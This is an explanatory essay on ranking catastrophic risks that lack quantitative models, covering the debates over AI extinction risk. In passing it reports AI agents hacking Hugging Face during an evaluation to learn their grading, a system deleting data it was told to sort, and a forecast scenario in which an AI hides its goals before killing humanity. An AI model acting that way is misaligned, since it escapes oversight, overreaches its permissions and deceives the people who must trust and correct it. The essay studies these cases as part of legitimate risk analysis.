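# Unmodelled catastrophic risks: how they are prioritised when evidence is thin

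## What makes a risk unmodelled, and why the gap matters

An unmodelled catastrophic risk is a possible disaster on a vast scale with no accepted quantitative model. The data may be missing, an existing model may leave the disaster out, or nobody may have thought of it. Governments, insurers and researchers usually rank dangers by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, so a disaster without a probability has no obvious place in the ranking. Risk analysts, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how to treat such risks. Their cases include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, particle physics experiments and advanced artificial intelligence.

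A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a vast scale, but from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. The definitions that Congress enacted in 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, are narrower and limit existential risk to extinction. Under the statute, a permanent collapse with survivors is instead a "global catastrophic risk", a term that covers anything bad enough to significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

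### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that might happen, but decision theorists use the word more strictly, for a situation in which the probabilities are known. This stricter usage comes largely from the American economist Frank Knight.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) described three cases. Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six from the die itself, without a record of past throws. An insurer can't work out the chance that a house will burn down by inspecting it, but can estimate that chance by counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count. The first two cases are ordinary risks, while the third is an example of what economists now call Knightian uncertainty,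 in which people know the possible outcomes (the extension pays for itself or it does not) but cannot assign them probabilities.

In Knight's account, the manufacturer forms an estimate, then a second estimate of how far to trust the first, and acts on both. Knight argued that such a figure looks like a probability because it is a fraction between zero and one, but it isn't based on any class of similar cases. In his urn example, one person knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, and another knows that there are three reds to every black. If both have to bet on drawing a red, the first must act as though the chance were 50%, while the second can use 75%. Both have a number, but only the second person's is based on the proportion of red balls in the urn. Much of the later disagreement over probabilities for unprecedented disasters is about how much that difference should matter.

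Some economists think Knight's distinction is overblown. According to MIT News, they argue that real events are so complex, and past data so likely to become outdated, that "risk" would apply to little outside a casino. Sven Ove Hansson comes close to agreeing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). He says that the only clear cases of known probability are textbook dice and coins, and that anyone who treats a real decision as one "under risk" has chosen to simplify it. Knight himself allowed for every gradation between a uniform group of insured lives and a one-off judgement.

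Being unmodelled is a matter of degree, and somebody has to judge when the records are good enough. A rare risk is not necessarily unmodelled. No one has seen an asteroid strike that could end civilisation, but Bostrom can cite observed impact distributions and physical models to support a very low extinction risk from asteroids over the next century. He finds no comparable evidence for new technologies, because humanity has no track record of surviving them.

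Deep uncertainty goes further than the uncertainty facing Knight's manufacturer, who at least knows that the aim is profit. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. An eighteen-year-old choosing a profession may face all three. She does not know what will drive demand for the work in thirty years, cannot estimate the probabilities, and may want different things from life at fifty.

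### Three ways a risk goes unmodelled

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) breaks risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad the consequences would be, and over what period. Models can fail to capture a disaster on more than one of these questions.

Often people can describe a disaster but have no data on how likely it is. For nuclear war, the only direct evidence from wartime is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the weapons, alliances and warning systems have all changed since. Analysts can add false alarms and near misses, but a near miss usually leads someone to fix the fault, so it is hard to say what it implies about the next one. The record for nuclear terrorism is little better. The National Academies committee found 13 radiological attacks in a large terrorism database, but one person carried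 out ten of them by sending envelopes of radioactive minerals to government offices in Japan over three days. Dividing 13 by the number of years would give a rate, but it would be of little use for estimating the risk of a terrorist nuclear bomb in a city.

Mirror life is a newer example with even less data. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known living things use. Immune systems evolved to recognise molecules of the usual handedness, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Glickstein (2026) reports in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that no such organism exists and that scientists might be able to develop one in ten to thirty years. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group that raised the alarm, said in a statement carried by IFLScience that there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

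People can estimate the harm an event would cause without knowing how likely it is. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, for example, has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The program specified the street corner, the size of the charge and the wind speed, but not the probability of the attack.

In other cases a model gives a number but omits the disaster or its extreme forms, and the omission is easy to miss because the risk already has a figure. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If an engineer assumes that the valves fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But one fire could destroy all of them, or the same maintenance mistake could be repeated at each valve, so the true chance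 may be thousands of times higher even though the arithmetic is correct. Something similar happened to investment banks before the financial crisis of 2008. MIT News suggests that they may have thought they could judge the odds because their risk assessments looked precise, and that many held back from trading and lending when they found the assessments inadequate.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but never seen, and those that they have not imagined. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver knows what liver damage is and has to find out how often the drug causes it. With the most capable AI systems, the paper argues, analysts cannot even list the possible events. That would be worse than Knightian uncertainty, because probabilities attach to a set of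 describable outcomes and here the set is incomplete. The argument fits some AI dangers better than others, because people have already described some AI disasters in detail, including one the paper discusses, in which an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon.

A risk can move from one of these groups to another. Scientists had already begun early work towards mirror bacteria when 38 authors from nine countries published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genomics research centre. The warning turned a danger few people had considered into one that officials could discuss, although the possible harm was the same as before and still had no probability attached.

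### What a blank does to a ranking

The usual way to compare dangers is by expected loss, which is the probability of each event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over events. Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the seventeenth century, but Hansson traces the practice of calling the result "risk" to an American study of nuclear reactor safety from 1975. This is now the standard technical meaning of the word in many fields, and some analysts accept no other.

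Suppose that a country faces three dangers. The numbers are invented.

| Danger | Chance in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Epidemic | 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| Unmodelled disaster | unknown | 5 billion | unknown |

When an official sorts the table by its last column, the epidemic comes first and the flood second. The third danger has no figure in that column, so the official will probably drop it or move it to an appendix, and the minister will see a total of 520 expected deaths a year. The full total is 520 plus 5 billion times an unknown probability, so reporting 520 treats that probability as zero.

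Nobody has evidence that the disaster's probability is zero. The disaster would match the epidemic if its chance were 1 in 10 million a year, since 5 billion divided by 10 million is 500, and it would match the flood at 1 in 250 million. Leaving it off the list therefore has the same effect as judging it less likely than 1 in 250 million a year, which is a very strong claim to make unintentionally. Bostrom makes the general point that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify.

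The same difficulty arises in real assessments. The 2022 law also ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk. In the resulting RAND report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards but estimated likelihoods only where they found it feasible.

It is tempting to conclude that the disaster should go to the top of the list. The example does not show that. The figure of 1 in 10 million came from working backwards from the epidemic, and carries no information about the world. Other choices give other rankings:

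| Chance chosen for the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | first |
| 1 in 10 million | 500 | level with the epidemic |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | between epidemic and flood |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5 | last |

We cannot tell from experience which of these rows is right. Ten thousand years without the disaster would be 99% likely if the true chance were 1 in a million a year, and all but certain if it were 1 in a billion. Someone who wants to rank the disaster first and someone who wants to rank it last can therefore each find a probability that supports their ranking, and neither can prove the other wrong from the record.

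Published estimates can be far from the break-even point. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the question, but that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. Spread evenly, 10% a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten thousand times the chance at which the invented disaster and the epidemic rank equally. The comparison is loose because the estimate covers all existential risks together, but it suggests how much the ranking can depend on judgement.

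The figure in the harm column also depends on the analyst's choices. Five billion deaths would leave roughly three billion people alive, so the invented disaster is catastrophic but not necessarily existential. For extinction, one analyst might count only the people alive at the time, while Bostrom would add the future people who would never exist, at least 10 million billion on his most cautious estimate. Using his figure in the table lowers the break-even chance to 1 in 20 trillion a year.

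Even if everyone agreed on the expected deaths from each risk, ranking risks by that figure would compare only the size of the problems. A government deciding where to spend also needs to know what its money would change. If a flood barrier halves the flood risk, it saves ten expected lives a year, but for the unmodelled disaster, it may not be clear what to build.

People have taken four broad positions on what to do when a risk has no modelled estimate. Some hold that a disaster should not be considered for money and attention until there is a model of it that others can test. Critics of the whole discussion go further and regard concern about human extinction as alarmist and a distraction from harms that are already happening. Many forecasters and philosophers reply that every serious risk should get a rough probability, because people who refuse to state one will act on one anyway. Specialists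 in deep uncertainty prefer to do without a probability and look for choices that turn out acceptably whichever one is right.

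## The view that a risk needs a model before it earns priority

Historical evidence is not enough to rank an unmodelled disaster against other risks, so some economists and computer scientists argue that such a disaster should not be considered for priority until someone has built a model that others can inspect and test.

The best argument for this view is that people can imagine far more disasters than they have the money and attention to address, and without some filter those resources will go to whoever tells the most frightening story. A model is a good filter because its author has to write down the assumptions, so a critic can challenge one of them without disputing the whole story. If the model also predicts events that should happen before the disaster, people can check those predictions and drop the model if the predictions fail.

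Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that a risk needs a model before it earns priority. He uses a formula in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For a flood, these would be the chance that the river overflows, the value of the houses on the plain and the share of that value the water would destroy. For extinction by AI, everyone is exposed, but Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard to give it a definite probability.

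Even when the hazard is definite, the available data may be little help in estimating the risk of disaster. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating extinction risk by counting the deaths AI has caused so far and extending the trend. There are too few deaths for a good trend line, and any result would probably be a very low chance of extinction. It would also be based on today's systems, while people are worried about future ones.

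### Cowen's challenge

The American economist Tyler Cowen said in a May 2023 interview on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI was supposed to end the world. As far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. For Covid and climate change, he said, anyone can look at several models, judge them, and see how they do against data. He invited people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science" by showing their models and assumptions. Instead, he said, they wrote very long pieces online that piled up arguments and raised anxiety. He also thinks they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).

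Cowen was asking for explicit assumptions and a test against data. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the economist Charles Jones have both made their assumptions explicit. Carlsmith set out a six-step argument with a probability for each step, and Jones modelled the trade-off between faster growth and the risk of extinction. But in both cases the chance of disaster comes from somebody's judgement, so neither meets the request for a test against data.

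It isn't clear that any model of extinction could be tested against the event it predicts. Climate scientists can check their models against the warming that has happened, but not against warming that ends civilisation. The same goes for models of a pandemic far worse than any on record. It is reasonable to ask for tests of the earlier steps towards a disaster, such as whether AI systems evade human control, but the last step can't be tested unless the disaster happens.

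### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defended the view more carefully in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published on the site AI as Normal Technology. Their objection is narrower than Cowen's. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to people making them as an academic exercise, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. They argue that a probability carries no authority by itself, and that readers would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

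One kind of evidence is a record of similar cases, like the one Knight's insurer had for house fires. For car accidents, the choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimated risk by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

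A forecaster could also reason from a theory of how the event comes about. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than the astronomers', and the estimates don't address loss of control.

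The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The 75th percentile estimate among the experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer.

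Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare risks, because nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating them. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of a better score.

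That conclusion is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough, and someone could collect that many. Their point about similar cases is harder to answer, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not extend to extinction. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stating probabilities lets others track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, but doubt that success at them shows whom to believe about extinction.

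Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A private person can act on a hunch or give odds on a horse race without explaining why, but a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must justify this to the people who lose by it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they set aside the possibility that forecasters are underestimating the danger.

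They still want governments to adopt policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. One reader commenting on the essay objected that if forecasts about AI are this unreliable, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

Both have stood by the argument since, and they still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in *At a glance*, their guide to their own writing. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a risk speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question.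 The paper also classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, as speculative.

The evidence has changed more than Kapoor and Narayanan's position. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community. An incident like this is direct evidence about loss of control, though it does not yield a probability of extinction. It weakens their 2024 claim that little evidence could change a forecaster's mind either way.

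### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen had drawn criticism before the podcast for a March 2023 blog post, which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that when the printing press and fossil fuels first came into use, nobody had any real idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism" and concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

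Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not know what to expect, but they would not see that as a reason to relax.

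Alexander considers three better arguments Cowen might have meant and rejects them all. The first is that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. Alexander replies that one could just as well start from the fact that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which gives an estimate near 100%, and Cowen offers no reason to prefer either comparison. The second is that extinction is only one of very many possible outcomes. Alexander objects that, by this reasoning, thinking up more stories in which the aliens are friendly would make the starship safer. The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who found no study showing that the new coronavirus passed between people, told the public there was no evidence that it did, and resisted quarantine.

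The charge that Cowen uses uncertainty to shrink the risk fits one step in his argument. He calls extinction by AI a distant possibility "just like every other future", and says the fact that it is on a par with the others should not impress anyone. This reasoning doesn't work. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and humanity died out in twenty of them, each future would be a distant possibility, but the chance of extinction would be 20%.

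Alexander's charge is unfair to Cowen's post as a whole. Cowen expects a great deal of disruption, some of it bad, and he supports work on AI alignment and has funded some. Alexander quotes him on the disruption but leaves out the alignment work and Cowen's reasons for going ahead with AI, which do not depend on things turning out fine. Cowen argues that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks and that a pause might hand the lead to China, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. Someone can dispute all of these claims without finding a fallacy in them. Their main weakness is that they are predictions. Cowen says that nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, yet in the same post he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably.

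He treats how powerful AI may become as a separate question from whether it will cause a disaster. The Book Haven, a blog at Stanford, quotes him saying in a later interview that he has never been convinced AI will destroy the world. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he has also joined hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

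### Do higher stakes call for more evidence or less?

The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in the 1980s that a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet. He also held that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes if anyone is to take them seriously. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of how researchers estimate existential risks, opens with this maxim and adds his observation that nobody can test such a prediction by experiment, "at least not more than once". The maxim makes sense as a guard against false alarms, because people who believe the world is about to end may accept drastic measures, and only the event itself can prove them right.

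The philosopher Huw Price draws the opposite lesson from high stakes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he defends the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months before the January 1986 launch that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast below freezing, they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled". The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven.

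Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that institutions set the burden of proof according to which mistake is worse. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants extinction risks handled the way an emergency room handles possible heart attacks, while Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about restrictions is closer to a criminal court's approach.

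The *Challenger* case only partly supports Price. The engineers had designed the system and had data on what cold did to the seals, so they nearly had the kind of model Cowen asks for. They also wanted only a delay, which is a much smaller step than halting a whole technology. Price concedes that their expertise was unusually clear, but says the gap in evidence between this case and AI is one of degree. The case is also awkward for the other side, because NASA did have a number. Its managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100.

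For AI that threatens the species, Price suggests a ceiling of very roughly 1 in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. Nobody could show that an unmodelled risk is below that ceiling, so, taken literally, it would mean that no such risk could be set aside, however fanciful. Price responds by relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and notes that the probabilities they give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor reject these estimates, so the response is unlikely to persuade them.

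Sagan and Price both write about taking a danger seriously, which can mean either believing a prediction or just checking it. It makes sense to require strong evidence before believing that the world will end, but not before checking the prediction, because checking is how people get the evidence.

### Regulating without exact numbers

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor with legal arguments in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He thinks the principle about beliefs reasonable people can reject would invalidate a large share of existing law. Where a new technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose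 worst outcome is least bad. He concludes that meaningful regulation of AI is better than waiting.

The history is a good answer to anyone who demands exact figures before any regulation, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that governments should ignore the risk. Tokson grants that AI is more uncertain than his other examples. His maximin argument also assumes that the worst outcome under regulation is better than the worst outcome without it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this because they think that limiting who may build AI concentrates power and creates a single point of failure.

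Tokson relies heavily on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the tournament, the median among AI experts was 3%. The questions and the people differed, which is a problem for relying on either result.

He also argues that there are past cases to learn from. An analyst can split extinction by AI into parts, each with some precedent. Machines already surpass people at some games and tests, which is a precedent for developing AI that surpasses people. Systems that have misbehaved are a precedent for misalignment, including one that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it all. The species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out are a precedent for the extinction itself. The analyst can then multiply the probabilities of the parts to get a probability for the whole.

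This method has a discouraging record outside AI. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Each was the chance of a laboratory infection multiplied by the chance that biosecurity would then fail, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Readers can at least see which input caused the gap, which they couldn't do with bare numbers. But if two models of the same design can differ this much, a rule that ranks any risk with a model will rank some risks on very poor estimates.

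A strict model requirement would also favour asteroids over AI or engineered pandemics because scientists understand asteroids better, whichever of them is more dangerous.

### Investigating, spending and restricting

Much of the disagreement depends on what a model should be required for. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a risk needs one before it can be investigated. Cowen has paid for alignment research, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks. In 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. Requiring a model before funding research would be circular, because models come out of research. Astronomers could estimate a 2% chance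 that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth only because someone had already paid for telescopes. Research funders still need a way to choose among risks, but they can look for a plausible mechanism and some worried specialists.

Spending on protection is harder to judge, because the money could go to a flood barrier instead. Narayanan and Kapoor propose funding measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as early warning systems and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some of this work cannot wait for a model. The Institute for Law & AI argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, so they have to start before the dangerous systems exist. But requiring all spending to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible would exclude anything useful only in the disaster. That would rule out a stockpile of drugs against mirror bacteria,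 and most insurance. For that kind of spending, somebody has to judge how likely the disaster is, with or without a model, and that judgement matters more as the cost grows.

The case for demanding strong evidence is strongest when a government wants to restrict people. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a measure needs stronger justification when it responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against releasing AI models would meet all three conditions, while a law requiring companies to report accidents would meet few or none.

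Their liberal premise, however, requires only reasons that reasonable people could not reject, and a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide them. The *Challenger* engineers had good reasons for a delay even though there was no agreed probability of failure. The influenza researchers had a model, but a reasonable person could have rejected either of their answers. The harm from waiting also matters. A quarantine in the first weeks of an epidemic may be worth imposing on thin evidence, because officials can lift it when better evidence arrives but cannot go back and impose it earlier.

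## The view that concern about human extinction is alarmist

People who want a model before they prioritise a risk can still agree that somebody should study it, but other critics object to the warnings themselves. They call people who warn of human extinction alarmists, or "doomers" if the subject is AI. Some mean that the disasters are implausible, or that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Others mean that the warnings do harm, because they make people give up, distract from damage that AI is already doing, enrich the companies that issue them or give governments an excuse for dangerous measures.

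Only the complaints about plausibility and past forecasts bear on whether the risk is real. A warning can spread despair or raise a company's share price and still be true. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made most of these complaints. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he worries about the psychological effects of constant talk of doom, but grants that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real".

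Pinker calls climate change and nuclear war real and far from solved, and wants people to treat them as problems to work on. He put extinction by AI in a different class, alongside the Y2K bug, the 1990s fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000.

The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who reproduced Hubinger's post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), thinks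 the fear is sincere but the extinction scenarios are absurd.

### Are the scenarios plausible?

Pinker's 2018 essay disputes two scenarios in which AI kills everyone. In the first, the AI seeks power. Pinker replies that this confuses intelligence with dominance, which evolution combined in humans but a designer need not combine in a machine. In the second, the AI destroys humanity by accident while single-mindedly pursuing a goal people gave it. Pinker says this assumes that people could be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and that the machine could work out how to rewire brains yet make elementary mistakes about what its makers meant.

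The point about dominance shows that a designed intelligence could be harmless, but not that developers know how to make it so. Hubinger says that his company doesn't know how. Anthropic and its competitors are going ahead anyway, which weakens Pinker's assumption that nobody would be so foolish. Testing isn't a complete safeguard, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

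Pinker's objection to the blundering machine applies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into raw material because someone told it to make paperclips. It doesn't apply to one ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which a superintelligent AI understands people very well but has different goals. The AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, waits until people believe that alignment is solved, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

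On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reward put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He also repeated an argument he had used in 2022 against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

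In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (6 October 2026), Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. His argument doesn't depend on a deeper theory. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level. He also reminded Pinker of his 2022 guess that larger models would not get past GPT-3's failures at simple sums, and of his 2023 doubt that AI would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

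Alexander is right about the record, which is a good reason to distrust Pinker's sense of what AI won't be able to do. But the reply doesn't answer all of Pinker's argument. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, whereas someone designing a new pathogen has to grow it and see what it does. An AI far better than people at reasoning might still have to wait for experiments, and somebody might notice them. That would slow down an AI trying to kill everyone and give people chances to stop it. The attempt could still succeed, since human weapons programmes also needed experiments.

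Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027* and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. He also points out that 2027, the year its authors considered most likely, was about six weeks away, but adds that their median dates were later. The scene he quotes takes place in mid-2030, so the end of 2027 will not test the forecast of extinction.

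Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026) observes in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

Pinker has also complained that people who worry about AI add "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning. Cowen quoted the remark, and largely agreed with it, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). The complaint is fair when applied to any one detailed story, because each extra step makes the story less likely. *AI 2027*, for example, is almost certainly wrong in its details. But, as with Cowen's many possible futures, the relevant probability is the total across all the stories that end in extinction.

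Marcus makes a better objection. He expects superintelligent machines eventually and grants, for the sake of argument, that they might try to take over, but he asks how they would then kill every single person. He says he has never seen anyone who fears extinction answer this with any sophistication, and he finds the answer in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing. *AI 2027* gives only part of a sentence to how drones "mop up" the people left in bunkers and submarines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, also doubts that extinction would be easy, and his *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

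People live all over the planet, so killing everyone would be much harder than killing most people. This is a good reason to put the chance of extinction well below the chance of catastrophe, but it gives little indication of how likely a catastrophe is. It also doesn't apply to existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as permanent control by machines.

Hardly anyone claims that current systems could do any of this. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down. The dispute is therefore about what future systems will be able to do, and people who called progress implausible have often been wrong in recent years.

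### The record of doomsday forecasts

Prophets have been announcing the end of the world at least since the Hebrew Bible, and Pinker thinks modern scientists are prone to the same habit. Forecasts of mass starvation and exhausted resources were also wrong, he says, because farming improved, birth rates fell and rising prices led people to find substitutes. The journalist Amanda Shendruk writes in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that religious predictions of the end have been wrong every time. Andrew Doyle gives a recent secular example, the ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026.

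The record of failed extinction forecasts is weaker evidence of alarmism than it looks, because anyone alive to check it will find that every such forecast has failed, whether the forecasters overestimated the risk or humanity was lucky.

Even without that problem, a long run of failures can't rule out a small risk. Suppose that people had issued a hundred independent warnings of extinction, each with a 1% chance of being right. Humanity would have had about a 37% chance of surviving them all, so a perfect record of failure would be no great surprise. If each warning had had a 50% chance, survival would have been close to impossible. The record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that the end is near, but a poor reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance at 1%. (Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can learn even this much from their own survival, as they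 could not have observed anything else.)

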